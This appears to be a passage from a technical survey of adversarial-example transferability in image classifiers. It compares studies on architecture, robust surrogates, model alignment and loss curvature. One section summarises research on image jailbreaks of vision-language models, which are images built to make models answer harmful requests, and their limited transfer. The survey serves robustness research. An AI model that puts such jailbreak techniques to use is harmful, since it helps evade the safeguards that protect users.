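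*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier findings that convolution tends to preserve high-frequency patterns, such as contrast between neighbouring pixels, while self-attention tends to preserve low-frequency ones, such as gradual changes across the image. An adversarial example built on a convolutional network may therefore rely on fine texture that a transformer smooths away.

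A vision transformer can also discard part of a perturbation in its first layer. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 colour values. ViT-S, a small vision transformer, multiplies them by a matrix to get 384 numbers, so at least 384 independent directions of change within the patch have no effect on the model. The gradient of ViT-S has no component in those directions, but a convolutional surrogate's gradient may, and that part of the perturbation doesn't affect ViT-S. This can't be the whole explanation, because the larger ViT-B turns each patch into 768 numbers and needn't discard anything.

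### From another seed to another family

Hwang and colleagues measured transfer between 69 undefended ImageNet models, using 50-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255. For each pair, they averaged the success rates in the two directions on images that both models classified correctly, then took the logarithm. They also compared versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-S that differed only in their training. The table shows their average scores converted back into percentages.

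| What differs between the two models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 69% | 67% |
| Optimisation settings, such as the learning rate | 57% | 68% |
| Training regime, such as data augmentation or self-supervision | 26% | 31% |
| Architecture (all 69 models) | 15% | 15% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than training. But the 69 models also differ in their seeds and settings, and partly in their training regimes, so the drop to 15% isn't due to architecture alone. Changing the training regime while keeping the architecture the same already brings the rate below a third. However, the regimes in that row include quite unusual ones, and the 15% is an average over both close relatives, such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and very different designs. We therefore can't tell from these figures exactly how much of the loss comes from architecture and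 how much from training.

They also sorted the 69 models into ten clusters by how well attacks transferred between them. The broad type of architecture predicted transfer best, but the design of the first layer mattered about as much as the choice of activation function or normalisation. The clusters don't exactly match the split between convolutional networks and transformers. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, is in the same cluster as the transformer Swin-T, and both start by cutting the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. ViT-S, also a transformer, is in a different cluster from Swin-T.

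In their 2024 conference paper *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, Ma, Farahmand and colleagues trained all their models themselves, which makes their results useful for comparison. They used 20 steps of PGD at 4/255 on images that the surrogate and the target both classified correctly. The table averages their results before any alignment.

| Surrogate | Separately trained copy of the surrogate | Other convolutional designs | Other plain ViTs | Swin |
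|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 61.5% | 45.5% | 22.0% | 22.7% |
| VGG-19 | 79.4% | 30.5% | 20.6% | 23.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 51.8% | 29.5% | 19.8% | 20.9% |
| ViT-B | 51.3% | 21.1% | 40.5% | 21.2% |

For adversarial examples made on VGG-19 and Inception-v3, most of the drop in attack success already occurs when the target is a different convolutional network. VGG-19's examples lose 49 points there, and only another 10 when the target is a plain ViT. ResNet-50's examples transfer better to other convolutional networks, partly because two of those networks are ResNets. ViT-B's examples transfer to Swin no better than to convolutional networks.

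The lowest rates are oddly similar. Examples from ResNet-50, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3 all fool ViT-B on 18% or 19% of images. The rates would probably vary more if some of these surrogates had more in common with ViT-B than others. Perhaps almost any perturbation of this size makes ViT-B misclassify some of these images. If so, plain PGD hardly transfers between the families. Szegedy and colleagues' random-noise control would help test this too.

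In 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues used the same kind of attack and the same budget as Ma and colleagues but got much lower rates. Their PGD examples, generated on an undefended ResNet-50, fooled an undefended ViT-B on 1.4% of images, compared with 18.9% in Ma and colleagues' experiment. Rates for the same pair of architectures can therefore differ by a factor of 13 between experiments. The two groups used different versions of the models, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues filtered their images more strictly.

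Here are their results for each target at 4/255, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Attack | ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 3.4% | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| BFA | 13.2% | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| MEF | 15.6% | 2.8% | 7.4% |
| OPS | 21.8% | 8.2% | 13.0% |

The attacks designed for transfer do best on the convolutional target, but PGD does almost equally badly on ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B, with a difference of one image out of 500. The choice of surrogate also matters, even between two convolutional models. At the looser budget of 16/255, OPS fooled ViT-B on 65.0% of images with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and on 92.8% with ConvNeXt-B.

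### One architecture, two kinds of training

Wang, Zheng and colleagues then held the architecture fixed. They attacked an undefended ResNet-50 with examples built on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and vice versa, again at 4/255.

| Attack | Undefended surrogate, robust target | Robust surrogate, undefended target | White-box, undefended | White-box, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.4% | 5.6% | 100.0% | 32.2% |
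| MEF | 1.2% | 6.4% | 100.0% | 18.6% |
| OPS | 2.2% | 2.2% | 96.4% | 13.4% |

PGD's 0.4% is two images out of 500. Adversarial examples made on the undefended ResNet-50 transferred better to an undefended vision transformer than to a robust ResNet-50. Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that a shared architecture isn't enough for transfer when the models differ in robustness.

Some of the difference, though, has nothing to do with what the two models share, because the robust ResNet-50 is hard to fool by any method. Even white-box PGD succeeds on only 32.2% of images. OPS succeeds on 2.2%, which is 0.07 times the white-box rate. On the undefended ViT-B, where a white-box attack would probably succeed on nearly every image, the ratio is about 0.08. By this measure, adversarial training reduced transfer about as much as switching from a ResNet to a ViT did.

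The opposite direction is more informative because the undefended ResNet-50 is easy to fool. PGD examples from the robust copy fooled it on only 5.6% of images. But those examples weren't strong, since they fooled their own surrogate on less than a third of images. The experiment also lacks a second undefended ResNet-50 with a different seed, which would show how well attacks transfer when both the architecture and the training match. Ma and colleagues measured that transfer rate at 61.5%, though on different images.

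### Do robust models grow more alike?

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) argue in *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all* that models with different architectures have more similar representations when the models are more robust. Representations are the activations inside a network as it processes an image.

Jones (2022) explains in an accompanying essay, *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, why the usual comparison is misleading. Suppose one network recognises cats by their ears and another by their tails. Most photographs of cats show both, so the two networks respond to the same photographs and look similar, even though they use different features. To separate the features, the researchers start with an image of another class, such as a toucan, and follow the first network's gradient to alter the image until the network represents it as it would a cat. The altered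 image should now have only the cat features that the first network uses. If the second network relies on other features, its representation won't match.

Nine architectures had an average similarity of 0.67, on a scale from 0 to 1, on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Similarity was much lower on the altered images, but it increased with the networks' robustness. The test resembles a transferred attack because it changes an image using one network's gradient and checks how another network responds. The low similarity between undefended networks is therefore consistent with PGD's poor transfer between them.

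*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, by Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. It measures how much overlap there is between the image changes that two networks ignore. The overlap was large for ResNets with the same kind of training, but smaller when one had standard training and the other adversarial training. With adversarial training, the overlap became large even between ResNets and VGGs.

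*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) confirmed part of the claim and challenged the rest. It used four measures of similarity, in case the original result depended on the one Jones and colleagues had chosen. On ImageNet, representations became more similar by all four measures as robustness increased. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the trend mostly disappeared for ordinary images but remained for the altered ones.

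Klabunde and colleagues also found that more robust networks agreed less often on the class of an ordinary ImageNet photograph. The disagreement seems to come from the last layer, which turns the representation into class scores. When they retrained only this layer, the robust networks agreed more often, although their accuracy fell. Similar representations therefore don't guarantee similar predictions, and an attack transfers only if it changes the target model's prediction. These findings don't establish how well attacks transfer between adversarially trained models of different architectures.

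### Tuning a surrogate towards another model

Ma and colleagues try to make a surrogate more like other models before the attack starts. They call this model alignment. It needs a second model, the "witness", which doesn't have to be the target:

1. Give the surrogate and the witness the same batch of training images.
2. Measure how far apart their predicted class probabilities are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical.
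3. Adjust the surrogate's weights to reduce this difference, and leave the witness unchanged.
4. Continue for one pass through the training data, then attack the adjusted surrogate as usual.

If alignment works by bringing the two models closer together, a transformer should be the best witness for an attack on transformers. The table shows the change in PGD's average success rate at 4/255, in percentage points.

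| Surrogate | Witness | Six convolutional targets | Three plain ViTs | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | +26.4 | +3.3 | +9.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B | −12.9 | −2.4 | −4.2 |
| ViT-B | ViT-T (a smaller ViT) | +10.0 | +43.8 | +20.0 |
| ViT-B | ResNet-50 | +15.0 | +36.6 | +21.2 |

Aligning a ResNet-50 with ViT-B made its adversarial examples transfer less well to every target, including another ViT-B. Aligning ViT-B with a ResNet-50 improved transfer to convolutional targets, but improved it more than twice as much to other ViTs. So the surrogate evidently doesn't just become more like its witness. Ma and colleagues suggest that a ViT can imitate a convolutional network more easily than a convolutional network can imitate a ViT, and cite earlier work on the layers of both families. That might explain why aligning the ResNet-50 with ViT-B worked so badly, but not why a convolutional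 witness helps so much on transformers.

Smoothing is a better explanation for that. The witness's predictions are probabilities spread over many classes, and training on them tends to make a model less confident and its loss smoother. When Ma and colleagues aligned ViT-B with ViT-T, the average length of its input gradient fell from 0.060 to 0.029 on clean images and from 0.184 to 0.055 on adversarial ones. The gradient on adversarial images went from 3.1 times as long as on clean ones to 1.9 times, so it also varied less over the distance an attack covers. A change of scale alone would not have altered that ratio. ResNet-50 showed the same pattern when they aligned it with ResNet-18.

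Aligning the surrogate with a smaller model from the same family also changed the perturbations, mainly at low frequencies, which Ma and colleagues associate with features that many models share. Smaller witness models generally worked better than larger ones, perhaps because a small model can learn fewer features peculiar to itself. Neither explanation requires the surrogate and the target to have similar architectures.

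### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and outputs text. It usually consists of an image encoder and a language model connected by a small network, so researchers can replace one part and keep the others.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 vision-language models with openly available parameters. They looked for images that would make a model give useful answers to harmful requests, and used another language model to score the answers. The images always worked on the models used to build them but had little or no effect on others, even when the models shared an image encoder or a language model, or when the researchers built an image on eight models at once.

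The attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. Three models that started from the same weights as the surrogate but were trained on extra data scored between 40% and 60%, up from about 15% without the attack. The surrogate scored about 87.5%. In another test, a version of the surrogate trained for two more passes through the same data scored about 40%, up from about 30% without an attack. A model that started from the same weights but went through a two-stage training process showed no transfer. All these models had the same architecture, so the drop in transfer came from differences in training.

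Schaeffer and colleagues contrast their results with successful transfer between image classifiers and suggest that vision-language models may be more robust to transfer attacks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because most results on classifiers count any wrong label as a success, while their images had to produce a particular kind of answer to many different requests. A better comparison is with attacks that must make a classifier give a chosen label. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' tests, plain PGD from ResNet-50 never made another undefended classifier give the chosen label, even at 16/255. So the failure to transfer between vision-language models may have as much to do with the difficulty of the task as with the kind of model.

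Wang, Zheng and colleagues later tested an easier goal, making a vision-language model answer a question about an image incorrectly. They kept the language model and the connecting network fixed and changed only the image encoder. All four encoders were vision transformers of the same design, one undefended and three adversarially trained. At 4/255, attacks built on the system with the undefended encoder succeeded on 35.0% of images against that system, but on at most 0.6% against the other three. Attacks built on those three succeeded on between 0.8% and 2.4% of images against the undefended system. White-box attacks on the three robust systems succeeded on only 13% or 14% of images, so these targets were hard to fool anyway. Still, the pattern is the same as for the two ResNet-50s.

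### How much credit bridging deserves

An attack that bridges architectures should help particularly against the other family, whereas one that simply transfers better should help against every target. OPS seems to transfer better in general. Compared with PGD, it raised the success rate of attacks from ResNet-50 at 4/255 by 18.4 points on ConvNeXt-B, 9.4 on Swin-B and 6.8 on ViT-B. The increases on the two transformers are large enough to matter, but they are smaller than the increase on the convolutional target. NHTR also seems to be a general improvement, since its advantage over PGN was about the same size on both families.

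Percentage points can mislead when the starting rates differ, but the ratios also show no sign of a special advantage for OPS on transformers. OPS's rate was 6.4 times PGD's on ConvNeXt-B, 5.9 times on ViT-B and 3.6 times on Swin-B. However, the PGD rates are so low that a few images could change these ratios considerably.

Model alignment offers the best evidence of bridging, because Ma and colleagues changed the witness and kept the surrogate, attack and targets the same. With ViT-B as the surrogate, convolutional witnesses raised success on the six convolutional targets by 11 to 16 points on average, and transformer witnesses by 4 to 10. The best transformer witness (ViT-T) gave 10.0 points and ResNet-50 gave 15.0. So about five of ResNet-50's 15 points may come from its being convolutional, and an attacker could have gained the other ten using only transformers. This estimate is rough,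 since the witnesses also differ in size and accuracy. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a transformer witness gave no gain, so the same split can't be calculated.

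## Do the gains hold against adversarially trained targets?

Most of the gains described so far come from attacks on undefended targets. Against adversarially trained targets and at small budgets, the gains shrink to a few percentage points or less. An attacker can recover part of the loss by building the examples on an adversarially trained surrogate, called a robust surrogate. Researchers disagree about whether robust surrogates help or hurt attacks on undefended targets.

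### Undefended surrogates at 4/255

Djilani and colleagues attacked two versions of ResNet-50, one undefended and one adversarially trained, on 5,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 4/255. Most of the transferred attacks used an undefended WideResNet-50-2, a wider relative of the targets, as the surrogate. LGV, the strongest of these attacks, fooled the undefended ResNet-50 on 90.1% of images and the adversarially trained one on 2.9%.

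With full access to the model, AutoAttack still found many weaknesses in the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The table compares AutoAttack with the transferred attacks on seven adversarially trained targets, but omits attacks that query the target.

| Target | AutoAttack | Best of ten transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 2.9% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 2.8% |
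| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 1.0% |
| Swin-B | 27.1% | 0.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 1.1% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 1.1% |

AutoAttack succeeded between 15 and 30 times as often as the best transferred attack. The four large models at the bottom, whose training also used heavy data augmentation and extensive pretraining, resisted both kinds of attack better than the ResNets did. Djilani and colleagues conclude that robustness to AutoAttack is a reasonable guide to robustness against attackers without access to the model.

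Transfer rates are a less reliable guide to robustness when models are closer in strength. Among the three ResNets, all ten transferred attacks fooled ResNet-18 least often, but AutoAttack fooled it most often, so judging by transfer rates alone would make the weakest of the three look the most robust. However, the transfer rates differ by only about a point, and most of the attacks share a surrogate, so they aren't ten independent tests.

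A larger budget helped the attacker somewhat, but at 16/255 none of the purely transferred attacks reached 20% success on the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Using five times as many steps raised their success rates by at most about three points. Results for flat-maximum attacks look stronger. MEF, for example, fooled four adversarially trained targets on 64.2% of images at the same budget. Differences between the targets probably explain much of this gap. The papers on flat maxima mostly tested older networks with ensemble adversarial training, which usually relies on one-step perturbations, and success against those networks doesn't imply success against a model trained with PGD.

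The ensemble mentioned earlier is a partial exception to the general resistance. It ranked second against AutoAttack but did worse than plain adversarial training against several transferred attacks. Djilani and colleagues saw the same pattern at perturbation sizes of 8/255 and 16/255.

### Matching the surrogate to the target

Djilani and colleagues then replaced the undefended surrogate with an adversarially trained one, keeping the same architecture, WideResNet-101-2, for most attacks. The change raised success rates by an average of 6.42 percentage points against robust targets but lowered them by an average of 35.19 points against an undefended ResNet-50. Both averages include two hybrid attacks that also query the target.

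The effect occurs with GHOST, an attack that uses no queries. GHOST randomly alters the surrogate's skip connections during the attack, so that the examples have to fool many slightly different networks. With the undefended surrogate, it fooled an adversarially trained Swin-L on 0.53% of images and the undefended ResNet-50 on 49.36%. Using the robust surrogate raised the rate on Swin-L to 8.16% and lowered the rate on ResNet-50 to 17.95%. AutoAttack's success rate on the same Swin-L was 49 times GHOST's rate with the undefended surrogate and about three times its rate with the robust one.

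The highest rate on Swin-L, 12.55%, came from BASES, a hybrid attack that combines several surrogates and adjusts the weight given to each based on the target's outputs. One of the robust surrogates added for this test was a Swin-B trained by the same research group with the same method as the target. A real attacker may not have a surrogate so similar to the target.

To find out why matching helps, Djilani and colleagues compared input gradients on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets were more similar to those of robust surrogates than to those of undefended ones, even when the architectures were very different. Their explanation is that undefended models share weaknesses that adversarial training removes, so an attack on an undefended surrogate mostly finds weaknesses that a robust target no longer has.

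Fenaux and colleagues tested the matching effect on a much larger scale, with nine attacks and 181 models. Their defended models come from RobustBench and use several kinds of defence. They ranked these models by accuracy under AutoAttack and used the worst, the median and the best as surrogates. The table shows how many percentage points the nine attacks added, on average, to the targets' ordinary error rates.

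| Dataset and budget | Targets | Undefended surrogates | Defended surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12 undefended | 71.4 | 14.7 to 22.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 66 defended | 2.5 | 7.2 to 9.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 68 undefended | 33.2 | 5.4 to 8.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 17 defended | 1.7 | 3.4 to 4.4 |

For each kind of target, defended or undefended, the attacker does best with a surrogate of the same kind. But attacks from every defended surrogate still added more errors on undefended targets than on defended ones. On ImageNet, for example, the median defended surrogate added 8.2 points on undefended targets and 4.2 on defended ones. The defences therefore reduced the damage whichever surrogate the attacker chose, but much less when the surrogate was defended too.

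The surrogate apparently doesn't need to be very robust. Even the worst defended surrogate produced attacks that worked better against defended targets than those from undefended surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues also took one CIFAR-10 model from each tenth of the robustness ranking and used it to attack the other defended models. Depending on the attack, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and its transfer success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and they conclude that the surrogate's robustness is not a significant factor. However, ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

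### What remains of the better attacks

The same experiment shows how much a better attack method helps against each kind of target. AutoAttack serves as a baseline because Fenaux and colleagues also ran it on surrogates and transferred the resulting examples. The table gives the added error on ImageNet in percentage points.

| Attack | Undefended surrogates and targets | Undefended surrogates, defended targets | Median defended surrogate, defended targets |
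|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 27.0 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| VNI-FGSM | 33.9 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| LGV | 38.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| PGN | 41.4 | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| OPS | 43.7 | 3.7 | 6.8 |

PGN, which looks for flat maxima, leads AutoAttack by 14 points when the surrogates and targets are all undefended. If only the targets are defended, its lead falls to one point. Against these targets, switching AutoAttack to the defended surrogate gains almost four points, more than any other method gains with undefended surrogates. With the defended surrogate, PGN's lead over AutoAttack rises again to about three points.

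The gains on defended targets look more impressive in relative terms than in absolute terms. With undefended surrogates, OPS adds four times as many errors as AutoAttack, but that is fewer than four extra errors per 100 images. The comparison between methods is also imperfect in the first two columns, because Fenaux and colleagues used the surrogates named in each attack's original paper where they could. In the last column, every attack uses the same surrogate.

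LGV gains little from a defended surrogate. Before attacking, it trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, which Fenaux and colleagues and Djilani and colleagues both suspect weakens the surrogate's robustness. LGV's other results fit that explanation. With the median defended surrogate, LGV still added 31 points of error on undefended ImageNet targets, while PGN added fewer than 10. LGV therefore inflates the average for defended surrogates on undefended targets. Without it, the median surrogate's average on ImageNet falls from 8.2 points to 5.3.

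### Keeping the defence secret

If attackers gain by matching the target, an owner might gain by hiding whether the model is defended. Fenaux and colleagues modelled this as a game in which the owner wants a low error rate and the attacker wants a high one. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the error rates, including ordinary mistakes, are:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
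| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the owner announces a defended model, the attacker will use a defended surrogate, and the error rate will be 36.41%. If the owner keeps the choice secret, the best strategy is to use an undefended model at random 21.53% of the time. The error rate is then 36.07% with either surrogate, so secrecy lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

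Secrecy helped the defender by at most 1.04 points against any one attack, and it didn't help in 7 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset. When the attacker could also choose among the attacks, secrecy helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10. The result supports the claim that disclosure can hurt the defender, but the harm is tiny compared with the benefit of defending the model. The secret strategy also means running an undefended model about a fifth of the time, which would be a bad tradeoff if an attacker ever obtained the weights.

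### Lightly trained models at 16/255

Awad and colleagues found a much larger matching effect. They assembled standard and adversarially trained versions of 36 architectures. For the main transfer experiment, they built adversarial examples on four small models and tested them on eight larger ones, using both versions of each. Their attack, MIG, averages the gradient over 20 copies of the image at different brightness levels, weights it by the pixel values, and adds momentum. The perturbation budget was 16/255.

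The table shows the targets' average accuracy. The first row gives their accuracy on the original images, averaged from the individual results.

| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.3% | 78.3% |
| Standard | 48.09% | 32.88% |
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |

Attacks from adversarially trained surrogates lowered accuracy to 13.16% on adversarially trained targets and 26.58% on standard ones. Awad and colleagues infer from this gap that adversarial training gives models a shared vulnerability. But the standard targets were 14 points more accurate before the attack, and both groups lost between 51 and 52 points, so by that measure they are equally vulnerable. Relative to their original accuracy, the adversarially trained targets lost 80% and the standard ones 66%, which supports the inference.

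The effect of the surrogate is clearer, because the targets and images stay the same. Switching to adversarially trained surrogates lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained targets by another 35 points. Accuracy also fell when the surrogate and target came from different architecture families. With examples built on a small vision transformer, the average accuracy of seven adversarially trained convolutional targets was 49% when the surrogate had standard training and 24% when it had adversarial training. With examples built on convolutional surrogates, the accuracy of the adversarially trained ViT-B was 55% after standard surrogate training and 19% after adversarial training. Transfer was even stronger within a family, and adversarially trained convolutional surrogates reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained convolutional targets to 9%.

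These models had only light adversarial training, however. Awad and colleagues trained with a budget of 2/255, an eighth of the attack's budget. They also used a form of adversarial training that needs less compute because it reuses each gradient computation to update both the perturbation and the weights. At 4/255, their ResNet-50 kept 13.2% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Djilani and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 35.0% under AutoAttack, a harder test.

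White-box PGD at just 5/255 reduced the average accuracy of the eight adversarially trained targets to 10%. Every perturbation allowed at 5/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so these targets had very little robustness left at 16/255. The 13.16% shows how effective a matched surrogate can be at a large budget, but it is weak evidence of how such attacks would do at the budget the targets were trained for.

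Awad and colleagues think robust surrogates work because they rely on features that many models share. In a photograph of an ostrich, the pixels that most influenced the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 outlined the head, body and legs, while the standard version depended more on feather texture and background. The explanation is plausible, but a few pictures aren't enough to establish it.

### Plain PGD against a specialised attack

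Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested transfer among four adversarially trained classifiers: ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B. PGD at 4/255 succeeded on an average of 5.8% of images across the 12 surrogate-target pairs. OPS, the strongest transfer attack in their tests on undefended models, averaged 5.9%.

The next table uses only their results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the other three architectures as targets, so we can compare them directly with the results for the undefended models.

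| Surrogate and targets | Budget | PGD | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All undefended | 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| All adversarially trained | 4/255 | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| All undefended | 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| All adversarially trained | 16/255 | 36.9% | 40.0% |

At 4/255, OPS loses its advantage over PGD when the models are adversarially trained. At 16/255, its lead is 3 points, compared with 66 between undefended models. Over all 12 pairs of robust models, its lead at 16/255 is 11.3 points (48.5% for OPS and 37.2% for PGD). At this budget, PGD transfers much better between these robust models than between the undefended ones, even though robust models are harder to fool.

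Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that robust models share so many sensitive areas that an attacker no longer needs a specialised method. They measured this by reducing each model's input gradient to a map that marks every pixel value as positive, negative or insensitive. The maps of two robust classifiers were consistently similar, but similarity was near zero if either model was undefended. This agrees with the gradient comparison by Djilani and colleagues.

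But OPS may be a poor attack on robust surrogates. When run directly on the robust ResNet-50 at 4/255, it succeeded less than half as often as PGD. An attack designed for robust surrogates might do better, and in Fenaux and colleagues' tests, PGN and VNI-FGSM kept a lead of about three points over AutoAttack. So the fact that OPS lost its advantage doesn't show that specialised methods are useless against robust targets.

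The title of Wang, Zheng and colleagues' paper, which claims that one breach exposes the whole family of defences, is too strong for classifiers at 4/255. White-box PGD succeeded on an average of 30.2% of images against the four robust models, and transferred PGD on 5.8%, about a fifth as often. That ratio is still high compared with the one for undefended models. PGD from the undefended ResNet-50 fooled other undefended models on 2.8% of images, although a white-box attack would probably have fooled them on nearly all.

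### Robust components in larger systems

The results on vision-language systems more strongly support the idea of a shared weakness. At 4/255, attacks transferred between Wang, Zheng and colleagues' three systems with robust image encoders (FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP) on 6.0% to 11.8% of images, compared with white-box rates of 13% or 14%. Attacks transferred between FARE and SimCLIP were nearly as effective as white-box attacks, succeeding on 11.6% of images in one direction and 11.8% in the other.

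FARE and SimCLIP both come from fine-tuning the CLIP encoder on adversarial images without labels, so they are unusually closely related. Their shared origin can't fully explain why attacks transfer between them, because attacks built on the original CLIP encoder never fooled either model at this budget. Their similar adversarial training presumably matters too.

The paper's most dramatic results concern purifiers, which clean an image before it reaches a classifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran PGD through one diffusion-based purifier and its classifier, then tested the examples on eight other purifiers. At 4/255, the attack succeeded on 58.0% to 96.2% of images, depending on the purifier. However, every purifier fed the same undefended ResNet-50, which the examples fooled on 87.6% of images without any purifier. Much of the attack's success therefore comes from fooling a classifier the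 attacker already has.

The shared classifier wasn't enough, because the perturbation also has to survive purification. Examples built through a simple averaging filter succeeded on only 7.4% of images against the purifier DiffPure. But purification doesn't change the classifier's weights, so these results don't apply to adversarially trained targets.

### Do robust surrogates help against undefended targets?

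Djilani and colleagues and Fenaux and colleagues found that robust surrogates make attacks on undefended targets much less effective. Awad and colleagues found that robust surrogates make these attacks more effective, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues report a very high success rate for attacks from one robust surrogate. The table shows these results. The studies measure success differently, so only the two figures within a row can be compared.

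| Study and measure | Attack budget | Undefended surrogate | Robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Djilani and colleagues, GHOST success rate | 4/255 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Fenaux and colleagues, added error on ImageNet | 4/255 | 33.2 points | 5.4 to 8.2 points |
| Fenaux and colleagues, added error on CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 71.4 points | 14.7 to 22.2 points |
| Awad and colleagues, total error | 16/255 | 67.1% | 73.4% |
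| Wang, Zheng and colleagues, PGD success rate | 16/255 | 6.2% (ResNet-50) | 78.5% (Swin-B) |

The different counting rules can't explain the conflict. Awad and colleagues include the targets' ordinary mistakes in their error rates, which can make an attack look stronger than it is. But both kinds of surrogate were tested on the same targets and images, so those mistakes raise both error rates by about the same amount and can't make the worse surrogate look like the better one.

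The perturbation budget is a better explanation. Robust surrogates did better at 16/255 and worse at the smaller budgets. A small perturbation often fails to fool even the robust surrogate, so the attacker has little to transfer. PGD fooled Wang, Zheng and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 on 32.2% of images at 4/255 and on 88.2% at 16/255. If robust models rely on features that other models also use, an attack large enough to disrupt those features should work on undefended targets too.

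The vision-language experiment is the most direct evidence, because only the budget changed while the models and the attack stayed the same. Attacks built on the three robust encoders fooled the system with the undefended CLIP encoder on at most 2.4% of images at 4/255, but on 28.2% to 31.0% at 16/255. The white-box success rate on that system rose only from 35.0% to 39.6%, so the larger budget helped attacks built on robust encoders far more than it helped the white-box attack.

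The perturbation budget used in training probably matters too. Awad and colleagues' surrogates were trained on perturbations of only 2/255, and the attack was eight times as large. The robust models in the other two studies come from RobustBench, which tests them at the same budgets as the attacks. A surrogate trained on small perturbations may also have more in common with undefended models.

Architecture accounts for another part of the difference. In Awad and colleagues' experiment, robust surrogates did better on average, but standard surrogates did better when the surrogate and target were closely related. Examples built on the standard DenseNet-121 reduced the standard DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.5%, while those built on the robust DenseNet-121 reduced it to 12.0%. The same happened between two EfficientNets and between two vision transformers. Djilani and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50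 with examples built on a WideResNet. These architectures are also closely related, which may have favoured the undefended surrogate. Architectural similarity can't explain Fenaux and colleagues' results, since they averaged over 68 undefended ImageNet targets.

The 78.5% from the robust Swin-B is the most striking result in the table but the weakest evidence. It is an average that includes an undefended Swin-B target, which the attack fooled on 95.6% of images. Without that target, the average is 72.8%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues don't report results for an undefended Swin-B surrogate or state the robust one's training budget, so the comparison with ResNet-50 can't separate the effect of architecture from that of adversarial training. Even without adversarial training, switching the surrogate from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-B raised OPS's success rate from 71.9% to 95.5%.

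A cleaner test would train several copies of one architecture at perturbation budgets from zero to 4/255, then use each copy to attack the same undefended targets at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. If the attack budget explains the conflict, attacks from the more robust copies should transfer less well than attacks from the undefended copy at 4/255, but equally well or better at larger budgets.

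## What a smoother loss does to the target itself

Adversarially trained targets resist white-box and transferred attacks, and they have a smoother loss than undefended models. If their protection comes from this smoothness, a model's owner could train for it directly, without generating adversarial examples. But a smoother target might respond more like the attacker's surrogate, which would make transferred attacks more effective.

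### Curvature and the smallest fooling perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated how far an attacker has to move an image if the target's loss is quadratic nearby. Suppose a two-class model gets an image wrong once its loss exceeds a threshold $t$. Let $c = t - L(x)$ be the rise in loss the attacker needs, $g$ the input gradient, $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian (assumed positive), and $u$ the matching eigenvector, with length 1. If the loss has slope $s$ and curvature $\nu$ along a line, the distance the attacker has to move along it to raise the loss by $c$ is

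$$d(s) = \frac{\sqrt{s^2 + 2\nu c} - s}{\nu}$$

The length of the smallest fooling perturbation $r^*$ lies between $d(\|g\|)$ and $d(|g^\top u|)$.

The lower bound is the attacker's best case, where the gradient points along the direction of strongest curvature. The upper bound is the distance the attacker needs when moving along $u$.

If $c = 1$ and $\|g\| = 1$, the attacker has to move a distance of 1 on a linear loss. With $\nu = 4$ a distance of 0.5 may be enough, and with $\nu = 12$ a distance of 0.33. Lower curvature therefore helps the target, other things being equal. The two bounds are often close because the gradient tends to point roughly along $u$. The cosine between the gradient and $u$ averaged 0.43 in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples. With $\nu = 4$, those cosines give upper bounds of 0.61 and 0.52, compared with the lower bound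 of 0.5.

The size of the gradient matters too. If the loss is linear, halving its gradient doubles the distance an input must move to reach a given loss, for example from 1 to 2. A linear model's score has no curvature but can still be easy to change, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples.

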